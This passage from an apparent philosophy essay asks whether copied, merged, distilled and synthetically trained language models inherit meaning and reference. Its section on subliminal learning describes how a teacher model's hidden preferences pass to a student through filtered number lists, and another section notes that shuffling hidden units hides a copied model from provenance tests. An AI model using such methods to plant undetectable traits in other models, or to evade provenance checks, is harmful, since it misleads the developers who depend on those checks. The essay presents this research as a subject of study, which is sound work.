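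### Rounded, damaged and merged copies

Many copies are inexact. Developers often round weights so that a model fits on a smaller computer. If they round to the nearest 0.05, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.27 both become 0.25, while 0.31 becomes 0.30. The rounded copy still depends on the original, but small differences between possible originals no longer affect it. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared the language model Mistral-7B with a version rounded mostly to about 4 bits per weight. On a scale where 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction, the two scored 0.998. The rounded version scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

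Millikan holds that a thing can keep a function it can't perform, so rounding a model's weights can damage its abilities without removing its functions. If a rounded copy gets multiplication wrong, it can still have the function of multiplying correctly, in which case its wrong answers are mistakes. On a historical theory, this poor copy can therefore have content, while a perfect chance duplicate has none.

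A copy inherits nothing if a fault has filled its file entirely with zeros, because the file would be the same whatever the original's weights had been. Partial damage is less clear. If the damage destroys only the patterns for chess positions, the model as a whole might still have the function of playing chess, but it would have no state left that could misrepresent a position.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by taking a weighted average:

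merged weight = *α* × weight in model A + (1 − *α*) × weight in model B

Bin Adil and Aamir note that the models people merge are usually fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with very similar weights. Most of the merged model's patterns therefore have a common ancestor in the base model and can inherit their functions from it. A conflict could arise where fine-tuning had changed a function. If one parent model learned "football" from British sports pages and the other from American ones, a pattern in the merged model could descend from both uses, and its history wouldn't determine which sport it represented.

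Averaging the weights of a copy of the original with those of a chance duplicate would produce a file identical to both, since a weight of 0.27 in each averages to 0.27. If the original's weight had been 0.31, the copy's would have been 0.31 too, but the duplicate's would still have been 0.27, so the merged weight would have been 0.29. The merged file therefore depends on the original only half as strongly as the copy does. It is unclear what content the merged file would have on a historical theory, since nothing seems to correspond to half referring to Paris.

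### Old weights in a new job

Copies can also come to do something the original never did. In biology, a similar change can replace an inherited function. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. To explain such cases, some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

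Suppose an artist uses a copy of Othello-GPT only to decide which lights to switch on in a sculpture. At first, its patterns still have the function of tracking the board, because training is the most recent selection in their history. It is harder to say when they would lose this function, because selection requires variation and exact copies don't vary. The encyclopedia mentions Schwartz's proposal that, when variation is absent for a time, a trait keeps its function as long as it is still useful. On this proposal, the patterns would eventually lose their function, because tracking an Othello board is no use to the sculpture. A chatbot in ordinary use would keep its functions, even though nobody selects among its identical copies.

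A copy can also do the same job in a different place. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan imagines that somebody secretly moves Putnam to Twin Earth, where he takes his twin's place. His thoughts about "water" have a normal history and normal connections to his present surroundings, but the history involves one liquid and the surroundings contain another. She asks whether the question of what these thoughts refer to is more than verbal.

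The Othello clubs provide a similar case. If the first club gives the second a copy of its network, "d3" refers to one square going by its history and to the opposite square going by its present use. The network's moves are just as legal on either reading, so the second club could play for years without anybody noticing the mismatch. Millikan's doubt seems reasonable here, because copying can pass on a link to the past, but that link may not settle what a word refers to once its use has changed.

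### Tests of descent

Whether one model descends from another is also a practical question. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, hosts nearly three million model repositories, and more than 60% of them don't state what they derive from. They also describe a July 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group found a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's.

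In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a test based on the order of a network's hidden units. This order does not affect what the network computes, so it depends on the random starting weights. If two models started from separate random weights, similar units would be in the same places only by chance.

The test pairs each unit in one model with its best match in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. The result is a *p-value*, the probability that independent models would match at least this well. When one model was a fine-tuned version of the other, the p-values were at or below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest value the software could represent.

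Similar training data didn't cause a false positive. Zhu's group trained two models on the same text, with different starting weights and the text in a different order, and compared them at four stages with four tests. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which isn't surprising among so many.

Someone can hide a copy from the basic test by shuffling its hidden units. Zhu's group therefore designed another test for networks in which two sets of weights feed each hidden unit. A shuffle has to reorder both sets in the same way, so the test matches the two models' hidden units using each set separately and checks whether the matches agree. This test doesn't guarantee exact p-values, but its results for unrelated models were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

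Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the weights that lead into a block of hidden units by those that lead out of it. Shuffling the units doesn't change this product. They remove a component that separately trained networks also share, and compare the rest. Bin Adil and Aamir combine several measures and report a match only when they estimate that it is at least 90% likely.

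| Test | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, models with the Llama-7B design | 69 | 141 | Found all 69; the chosen p-value threshold sets the rate of false alarms |
| Thakur and Khoury, small networks | 30 | 22 | Every related pair scored above every unrelated pair |
| Thakur and Khoury, language models with about 30 million weights | 21 | 24 | Every related pair scored above every unrelated pair |
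| Bin Adil and Aamir, publicly shared models | 13 | 107 | Found all 13, with no false alarms |

These results are impressive, but the samples are small. Even if the 107 unrelated pairs were independent, zero false alarms among them would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir also tested their tool on a benchmark they built themselves.

Heavily altered copies are harder to classify. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses a coarse measure of shared ancestry that stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 after rounding, merging and pruning of up to 30% of the weights. A finer measure fell after rounding to 4 bits and after heavier pruning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a method called ICS worked well after rounding for most models but was unstable for one, OLMo-2-7B.

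Outputs are a less reliable guide than weights to whether one model derives from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that relies on a derived model's outputs being unusually similar to its parent's. The test can miss a derived model that somebody has changed extensively, and it can wrongly flag separately developed models that behave alike. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than those of some independently trained models did, even though CodeLlama derives from Llama 2.

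Thakur and Khoury point out that their score is symmetric, so a positive result shows only that two models share an ancestor, not which model came first. On a historical theory, that isn't enough to tell which contents they share. For example, two models may descend from the same base even though only one of them had further training on medicine.

All of these tests would classify a chance duplicate as a copy. For Zhu's test, this would be a false alarm, because the duplicate is independent of the original. The test allows for such errors, and its p-value indicates how rare they should be. Random bits are so unlikely to match GPT-2's weights that even someone who initially put the chance of copying at one in a trillion should conclude from a perfect match that somebody copied the file.

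Matching weights are much weaker evidence of copying for the nine-weight exclusive-or network, because a random search can find the same weights within minutes. If someone ran such a search without comparing the results to the original, a match discovered later is no evidence of copying.

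## What does a distilled model inherit from its teacher?

A distilled model inherits from its teacher only through the teacher's outputs. Its weights come from its own training run and are not copied from the teacher. The two networks can differ in size, so there may be no way to pair up their weights. Anyone applying a historical theory therefore has two histories to consider, the teacher's and the student's.

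### How distillation works

Developers usually distil a model to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard method. A network first computes a score, or *logit*, for each candidate word, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of word *i* = exp(logit of *i* / *T*) ÷ sum of exp(logit / *T*) over all candidates

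*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and there are only three candidates.

| Word | Teacher's logit | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 3 | Student's logit | Student, *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 6 | 66.5% |
| Lyon | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 0 | 9.0% |
| cheese | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 3 | 24.5% |

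This student gives "Paris" the right probability but has the other two words the wrong way round. Ordinary training on this prompt wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the next word in the text is "Paris", the teacher and the student both have a loss of −ln 0.950, about 0.05. Distillation compares all three probabilities, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each word, this multiplies the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, and then it adds up the results:

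0.665 × ln(0.665/0.665) + 0.245 × ln(0.245/0.090) + 0.090 × ln(0.090/0.245) ≈ 0.155

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. Its slope for each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, divided by *T*. The slope is about −0.05 for "Lyon", +0.05 for "cheese" and 0 for "Paris". The training program therefore adjusts the student's weights to raise the logit for "Lyon" and lower the one for "cheese". After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

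Hinton and his co-authors often added a second loss, with a lower weight, that compares the student's answer with the correct one. A small student usually can't match its teacher exactly, and they found that erring towards the correct answer helped. Other versions of distillation train the student on text that the teacher wrote, or have the student write the text and use the teacher's probabilities to correct it.

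The teacher's probabilities can teach a student about things that never appear in its training examples. Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits without showing the student a single 3. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities had indicated which of the other digits looked a little like a 3. This rose to 98.6% after the researchers increased the constant added to the student's score for "3".

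### When the teacher is wrong

Distillation rewards a student model for agreeing with its teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. Suppose the teacher answers "Istanbul" when asked for the capital of Turkey, which is Ankara. A student that also answers "Istanbul" has done what its training rewarded. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what its states represent, and there are at least three possible answers. These answers are inferences, because the theories behind them were not designed for distilled models.

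One answer is that the student's states represent the teacher's outputs. The state that produces "Istanbul" would then mean something like *the teacher gives "Istanbul" here*, and that representation would be accurate. This follows from the test that Williams takes from Shea, because in pure distillation only agreement with the teacher stabilised the student's dispositions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* supports a similar conclusion. If learning to predict text makes a model's states represent word statistics, learning to match a teacher should make them represent the teacher's probabilities.

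But a student whose task concerns its teacher doesn't necessarily represent the teacher. Someone predicting what a television weather forecaster will say might study the clouds, and their thoughts would then be about clouds. A student of Othello-GPT might likewise match its teacher's moves by tracking the board, because those moves depend on the board. The student's board patterns could then represent the board, by the argument Coelho Mollo and Millière give about pre-training. This is less plausible for isolated facts, since a student can't learn to repeat its teacher's mistaken "Istanbul" by tracking which city is Turkey's capital. Adding a loss for correct answers would help, because it rewards "Ankara" whatever the teacher outputs.

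A second answer is that the student's states represent whatever the teacher's states represent. This answer works best for names. On Koch's account, the teacher's word "Ankara" refers to the city because of the uses in its training text, and the student takes the word over from the teacher. This adds a link to the chain between the word and the city, but Kripke's theory sets no limit on the chain's length. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that an appeal to history can make reference look too thin, as if it were only a connection between a word and a thing.

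Millikan's theory could extend this answer beyond names. The student's habit of answering "Paris" arguably meets her conditions for reproduction, since it depends on the teacher's habit. The patterns behind the answer may not meet them, because distillation compares only outputs, and a student can produce the same outputs in a different way.

On the third answer, the student has whatever content its present organisation and use support. Functional-role theories lead to this answer because, on these theories, content doesn't depend on how the organisation arose. Shea's theory can lead to it too, since developers who release the student to answer questions give it that task. Hinton and his co-authors suggest thinking of a model's knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from any particular weights. On that view, a student that matched its teacher perfectly would have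 the same knowledge, and so would a chance duplicate if the mapping didn't have to be learned.

The second and third answers both imply that "Istanbul" is a mistake, but they can differ if people use the student in a new setting. Suppose the second Othello club, which labels the board from the opposite corner, distils the first club's network and uses the student for its own games.

| The student's states represent | Theories that support this | The student answers "Istanbul", like its teacher | "d3" in the second club's student |
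|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's outputs | Williams's test; *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, extended to teachers | Accurate | The teacher's output "d3" |
| What the teacher's states represent | Koch on names; Millikan on reproduction | False | The first club's square |
| What present use supports | Functional-role theories; Shea on design | False | The second club's square |

### Preferences passed on through numbers

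Students can also pick up traits that have no obvious connection with the outputs they learn from. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published their study in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated part of the study with models whose weights are public in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

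Researchers told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, using a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. They then asked it to continue lists of random numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. The student started from the same model, without the instruction, and trained on 10,000 of the remaining replies. A control student trained on lists from a model without the instruction. Finally, the researchers asked both students to name their favourite animal.

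Students based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named several of the animals more often than control students did. The effect was stronger for politicians. In one case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%. However, students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often, and the model Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's number lists from control lists, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

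*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original study, a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start with the same weights as their teachers. For example, suppose a teacher has two weights, and training raises the first by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.1. One of its outputs, unrelated to that training, rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and by 3 for each unit increase in the second, so the training changes this output by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

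A student that still has the starting weights gives an output that is 0.1 too high. Gradient descent corrects this by changing each weight in proportion to its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight changes by −0.01 and the second by −0.03. To check whether the student has moved in broadly the same direction as the teacher, we multiply their changes weight by weight and add the results:

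(−0.01 × 0.2) + (−0.03 × −0.1) = 0.001

The total is positive even though the first weight moved the wrong way. It always equals the step size times the square of the change in the teacher's output, so it can't be negative. If the teacher took one small step to lower some loss, a student that starts from the teacher's initial weights can't raise that loss by taking a small step towards matching *any* of the teacher's outputs, as long as the slopes stay roughly constant. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from other weights, because its slopes are different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons besides the teacher's step.

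Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same kind of guarantee for networks with separate outputs for a task and for matching. The calculation covers only one training step, whereas real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts over many steps, using a classifier with ten outputs for digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher but was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise.

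The student then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps were only slightly aligned with steps that would have improved its digit classification, but the alignment was positive about 78% of the time. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. This is good evidence that the alignment caused the transfer. In a similar set-up, Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the student did worse when training had moved the teacher very far from their shared starting point, as expected of a result that holds only near that point.

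It is harder to say when the effect occurs in language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% without it.

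Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute part of this. They found transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, even when they trained all its weights. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training text, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

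These results are consistent with the theorem, which says that a shared starting point is enough under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary. When Tang and colleagues had students match a teacher's probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But these students could learn directly from the teacher's raised probabilities for animal words. In the experiments that tested this, removing those words from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

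### Did the student inherit any content?

A student that learns to prefer owls started from the same model as its teacher, so its word "owl" already had whatever content pre-training had given it. Training on the teacher's numbers made the student more likely to choose that word, but that is no reason to think the training changed what the word is about.

The numbers don't seem to carry information about owls the way a sentence does. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same random noise to the weights of a teacher and its student. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, such as a cat lover's preference for nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. But the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the network has accidental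 links between animals and numbers, and that a student can learn from the numbers because it has the same links.

Transfer between separately trained models suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues also made new lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number, with no meaningful order. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

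*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often pick up related traits as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reaches the first student in a chain fades only slowly as each student teaches the next.

New abilities are a better test of inheritance than preferences, because the student doesn't have them already. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to apply a rule that turned four numbers into four others. A small random network defined the rule, so no text could have contained it. They then trained a student on the teacher's continuations of word lists and answers to unrelated instructions, with digits and task-related words removed. The student's answers accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct results, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple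 linear formula fitted to examples of the rule.

This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student that learned from the teacher's words alone picked up the format of the answers but not the rule. Words were enough for counting letters, which the student could already do, though poorly. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while its teacher scored 95.2%.

Theories that appeal to selection can disagree about this student. On Williams's test, its ability to count letters is a by-product. Training kept changes to the weights because they helped the student match the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and those changes also improved its counting, much as the heart's pumping also makes a sound. When the student miscounts, it hasn't failed at anything its own training rewarded.

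On Millikan's theory, however, the student's ability could count as a reproduction of the teacher's, because if the teacher had learned a different secret rule, the student would presumably have picked up part of that one. The teacher's ability has a function because training developed it for the task, and the student's partial copy might inherit that function even though the student performs it badly. The disagreement is over whether selection has to act on the student itself or can act on an ancestor.

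A student can sometimes reproduce its teacher's internal states too. Hadley and Gultepe gave a teacher a preference for cats by adding a fixed vector to its activations, and training changed the student's activations in a similar direction at the same layer. They found no such match when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt. A theory that relies on reproduction might therefore treat the two students differently even if they named cats equally often.

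### A student of the chance duplicate

If developers unknowingly use a chance duplicate of a trained model as the teacher, the student still goes through training, even though the duplicate never did. The duplicate gives the same probabilities as the trained original, so the student ends up with exactly the weights it would have had as a student of the original, provided that its starting weights, prompts and random choices are also the same.

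Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data, would also work with a Swampman teacher. A duplicate instructed to love owls would write the same lists of numbers as the original, and a student trained on them would change in the same way. The theorem behind subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, but it doesn't require them to have a shared history. So the fact that a student picks up a trait from its teacher isn't evidence that the teacher's states have content.

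In the strictest version of the case, the student starts from random weights and all its prompts are random strings, so its history goes back only to the duplicate. On Williams's test, the student still has content, because its training rewarded agreement with the duplicate. Its states represent the duplicate's outputs and can misrepresent them, even though the duplicate can't be wrong about anything. Similarly, a person can wrongly predict the path of an ant whose tracks mean nothing.

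If a student model can get content only from its teacher, a student distilled from the duplicate has none. Its names refer to nothing, and it reproduces habits that never had a function. If present use is enough to give a model content, students of the duplicate and the original have the same content as long as people use them in the same way. The verdicts in the table are all inferences from the theories.

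| Theory | Student of the trained original | Student of the chance duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Little or no meaning, unless links through text and a teacher are enough | No meaning |
| Kripke, as applied by Koch | Names refer | Names refer to nothing |
| Evans, as adapted by Grindrod | Uses names as a consumer, through its teacher | Takes no part in the practice |
| Wheeler on designers | Sentences are true or false, if posts can contribute through a teacher | Provides no truths |
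| Dretske | States are about what they indicated when learning recruited them, perhaps the teacher's outputs | The same, with the duplicate's outputs in place of the original's |
| Millikan on reproduction | Inherits the teacher's functions, as far as it reproduces the teacher | Inherits no functions |
| Williams's test | States represent the original's outputs | States represent the duplicate's outputs |
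| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Some content about the world, if tracking the world helped the student match its teacher | No content about the world, since no information about it reached the student |
| Functional role, internal only | Whatever its organisation supports | The same |

In practice, developers would probably use prompts written by people, and these would give the student a link to the world that its teacher lacks. Suppose the prompts mention Einstein and Ulm, but never together, and the student learns from the duplicate to say that Einstein was born in Ulm. On Koch's account, both names could refer, because the student learned to continue the uses in the prompts. The sentence would then be true, but only by luck, since nothing about Einstein's birth influenced the duplicate. The student can preserve its link to the world because training changes its weights, whereas the duplicate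 can borrow a name's reference only during a conversation.

The same could happen with Othello. If the prompts are transcripts of real games, tracking the board helps the student match its teacher's moves. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the student's board patterns could then come to represent the board. The student could misrepresent a square by copying its teacher, although the teacher's pattern for that square represents nothing.

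## Can a model trained on synthetic text refer to the world?

A student distilled from a chance duplicate can get a link to the world from its prompts, if people wrote them. A model trained only on text can get such a link only through that text, much of which is now synthetic. Whether the model's words refer to anything may therefore depend on what produced its training data. The theories of content cover little of this directly, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from them.

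### Models, rules and chance

Synthetic text can come from a model that learned from human writing, from a program that follows rules, or from chance. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), however, applies "synthetic" only to the output of trained models and calls the output of explicit algorithms "procedural data".

Any of these sources could produce the words "the capital of france is paris". A trained model produces them because people wrote similar sentences. A rule-following program might fill in a template from a table of countries and capitals, and its words would then be connected to Paris through the person who typed the table. Random typing on 26 letter keys and a space bar would produce these 30 characters about once in 27³⁰ (9 × 10⁴²) attempts.

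Some programs that generate training text simulate a domain instead of describing one. Othello-GPT learned partly from games that such a program generated at random. In those games, "d3" named a particular square only because the programmers followed Othello players' convention for naming squares.

A single document can combine text from several sources. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large language model from NVIDIA, describes practice questions about lawsuits between people from different US states. A program fills templates with random personal names and with states and types of lawsuit from fixed lists, and another language model rewords some of the questions. If a question mentions a Maria Lopez of Ohio, then on a causal-chain theory "Ohio" refers to the state, because the people who wrote the list used the word for that state. But "Maria Lopez" refers to nobody, even if real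 people have that name, because the program generated it at random.

### How much text do developers generate?

Most synthetic text for large models starts from pages that people wrote. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on data from DatologyAI, which generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents, for example as questions and answers. If all the generated text went into the final mix of 20 trillion tokens, the synthetic share would be about 40%, but the developers don't give the actual figure.

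Filtered web pages and synthetic versions of web pages together made up about 49% of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training text in the first phase and 38% in the second. The mixture also included other synthetic text, such as examples in the style of fine-tuning data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the shares of individual datasets for its model. Specialised datasets that NVIDIA (2026) describes as synthetic supplied 12.7% of that model's training tokens, and synthetic code supplied about another 3.6%, so at least 16% of the tokens were synthetic.

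Generated text also passes between developers. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to rephrase web pages, which produced 2.1 trillion tokens. NVIDIA publishes datasets of this kind, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports that they make up about 70% of the training text of another developer's model. What someone wrote about Paris on a web page can therefore reach Motif 3 through Alibaba's model and NVIDIA's dataset. On Koch's account, "Paris" still refers to Paris when Motif 3 uses it, because each model continues the uses of the name that it learned from.

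Synthetic text can also carry facts from its sources to a model. NVIDIA took factual statements from Wikipedia articles, had a Qwen model turn them into questions, and added the questions to the last stage of a smaller model's training. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40.24% to 50.16%. Some of this gain may have come from practice with the format, since many of the generated questions were also multiple choice.

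Researchers disagree about how much synthetic text is best. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that successful projects typically use less than 20%. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which compares about 600 models, finds that around 30% works best for rephrased web text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), every share from 10% to 90% beat web text alone, and 60% to 80% worked best. These studies used different generators and source pages, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even the study most favourable to synthetic text found that the original web text was still essential for common sense and variety of language.

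### Learning from brackets and grids

Procedural data usually isn't about anything. Jiang's group trained models on sequences such as balanced brackets and sorted lists before training them on ordinary data. Adding as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of procedural tokens improved the models' predictions. Models trained this way could reach the same loss with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics. In tests with small networks on tasks such as sorting and addition, shuffling the procedural sequences removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the order of the symbols.

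Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained language models on sequences of 12 × 12 grids in which each cell has one of ten values. A small network with random weights calculates each cell's next value from the cell and its neighbours, and the model learns to predict how the grid develops. Each sequence has its own random network, so the model has to work out the rule from the sequence. This initial stage, on 164 million tokens, improved later predictions of ordinary text by up to 6%, measured by perplexity. It worked better than an initial stage on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

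A later study, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It reproduced a 5.4% gain from the grids, but the gain depended on how the random starting weights were set. A different setting improved the models both with and without grids, but it helped the one without grids more, which closed the gap. With the same total amount of computing, training partly on procedural data never beat training only on ordinary text. Extra training on procedural data helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but not when it had a billion. The models also forgot what they had learned from procedural data once training on ordinary text began.

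Even a large gain wouldn't show that the grids had taught a model to refer to anything. Lee's and Jiang's groups both reset the table of vectors for individual tokens before training on ordinary text, so no word could get its meaning from a grid symbol or bracket. The models kept a way of processing sequences, such as looking back for an earlier item. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all pre-training on synthetic data and let a model "acquire semantics" from a small amount of human text. On a historical theory, that text would have to supply all the links between the model's words and the world.

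### Three identical corpora

Suppose three collections of text (corpora) match letter for letter. People wrote the *human corpus*. A model trained only on other human writing produced the *generated corpus*. Random typing produced the *chance corpus*. A developer trains a model on each corpus, using the same program, the same random seed and computers that round numbers the same way. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the text, so every training step changes the weights identically, and the three finished weight files are identical.

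None of these models is a chance duplicate in the usual sense, because training produced all of their weights. They differ in how their training texts depend on the world. If Lyon had been the capital of France, people would have written something different, and the generator that learned from them probably would have too, but the chance corpus would still have contained "Paris".

On Koch's account, names refer when used by models trained on the human corpus or the generated corpus, though the generated corpus adds another link to each causal chain. The model trained on the chance corpus may have the right design for preserving a word's reference, but that corpus contains no uses of names for the model to continue, so the words in it never had any reference to preserve.

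Wheeler's view in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* is harder to apply. Unlike the accidental duplicate he discusses, the model trained on the chance corpus has designers who built and trained it, but nobody meant anything by the text. Since Wheeler thinks that meaning depends on posts that people meant, he would presumably deny that this model provides truths. His thermostat example suggests otherwise, because a thermostat displays truths without learning from anyone's sentences, but a thermostat has a sensor that responds to the temperature, whereas nothing about France influenced this model's answers.

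Teleosemantics gives all three models functions, provided that training counts as selection. Each model's patterns developed because they helped to predict its text, so each model can represent the statistics of that text, as *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* says of pre-trained models. The model trained on the chance corpus can therefore make mistakes. If "Ankara" repeatedly follows "the capital of Turkey is" in its corpus but the model answers "Istanbul", it has misrepresented which word follows in the text. The model trained on the human corpus may have made that mistake and another about Turkey, while a chance duplicate with the same weights would have made neither.

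On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, content about the world also requires information about the world. The human corpus can supply this information, and so can the generated corpus if the generator passed it on, but the chance corpus can't, even if its sentences happen to match the facts. In their 2026 post, they allow that a model's contents may not match human concepts, because its training is so unlike a human life. The model trained on the chance corpus would be an extreme example, because its pattern for "Paris" would be about only a string in a file produced by chance.

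| Model | Could facts about France have changed the training text? | Names, on Koch's account | Functions from training | States about the world, on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the human corpus | Yes | Refer | Yes | Some |
| Trained on the generated corpus | Yes, through the generator's own training text | Refer, through an extra link | Yes | Some, if the generator passed on the information |
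| Trained on the chance corpus | No | Refer to nothing | Yes | None before fine-tuning |
| Chance duplicate | It had no training text | Refer to nothing | No | None at first |

Training explains why a model's weights fit its text, and the origin of the text explains why the text fits the world. For the model trained on the human corpus, neither fit is a coincidence. For the model trained on the chance corpus, the weights fit the text because of training, but the text fits the world by luck. Knowing that a model has a real training history is therefore not enough to settle whether it refers to anything outside its data.

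Later training can change whether the model refers to the world. If people rate the accuracy of answers from the model trained on the chance corpus, and further training strengthens the patterns behind its true answers, facts about France begin to influence its weights. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, those patterns could then come to be about France. The same ratings would change all three models' weights in the same way, so the files would remain identical.

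### Can a filter supply the missing link?

Developers seldom use generated text without checking it. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* describes STaR, a method that trains a model only on those of its own solutions that pass a correctness check. NVIDIA checks generated material with compilers and numerical tests. This filtering is a form of selection, though it selects text rather than weights.

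Suppose a program completes "The capital of France is" with a city chosen at random from a list of 1,000. A person then keeps only the true sentences, about one in every 1,000. The program would have produced the same mixture whatever the capital was, but if Lyon were the capital, the person would have kept the sentences that named Lyon. All the information about France's capital in the remaining text comes from her choices.

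A person who filters synthetic text may also start a causal chain by approving a sentence. If she reads it as English, judges it true and puts it in a corpus, she arguably uses its names herself, much as someone who signs a printed birthday card uses the words on it. A passer-by who merely reads an ant's tracks does less than this. If the person filtering the text checks only the spelling, she doesn't use the names to talk about anything, so her approval gives them no reference.

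Filtering can link a text to the world even if it removes nothing. Suppose a careful fact-checker reads the entire chance corpus, intending to delete every false sentence, and finds none. The text hasn't changed, so training on it gives the same weights as before. But each sentence is now there partly because it is true, since she would have deleted it otherwise. Under historical theories, the model could then refer to Paris, though it would not have done so if she hadn't checked the corpus. This result is as odd as the original verdict about the duplicate, and it follows from the same principle.

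Automatic filters link text only to what they test. Code that passes a test of whether it runs carries information about how the programming language works, but a comment in that code about the capital of France passes whether it is true or false. Proof checkers are a special case, because numerals may refer to numbers just through their place in arithmetic. If so, a checker makes a mathematical corpus more accurate without having to make its numerals refer. But it can't connect a word problem about trains from Paris to the actual city.

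Other filters have even less to do with a text's subject. Lee's group tested for complexity, keeping a sequence of grids only if a compression program couldn't shrink it to half its size or less. NVIDIA removes reasoning text that repeats itself or promotes nationalistic narratives. People also don't approve every sentence of synthetic training text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes generated translations into Indian languages that stay in the training data only if they pass an automatic quality check. People review samples to improve the prompts and checks, but they don't read every document. The translations can still refer, since they start from English documents.

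### Model collapse

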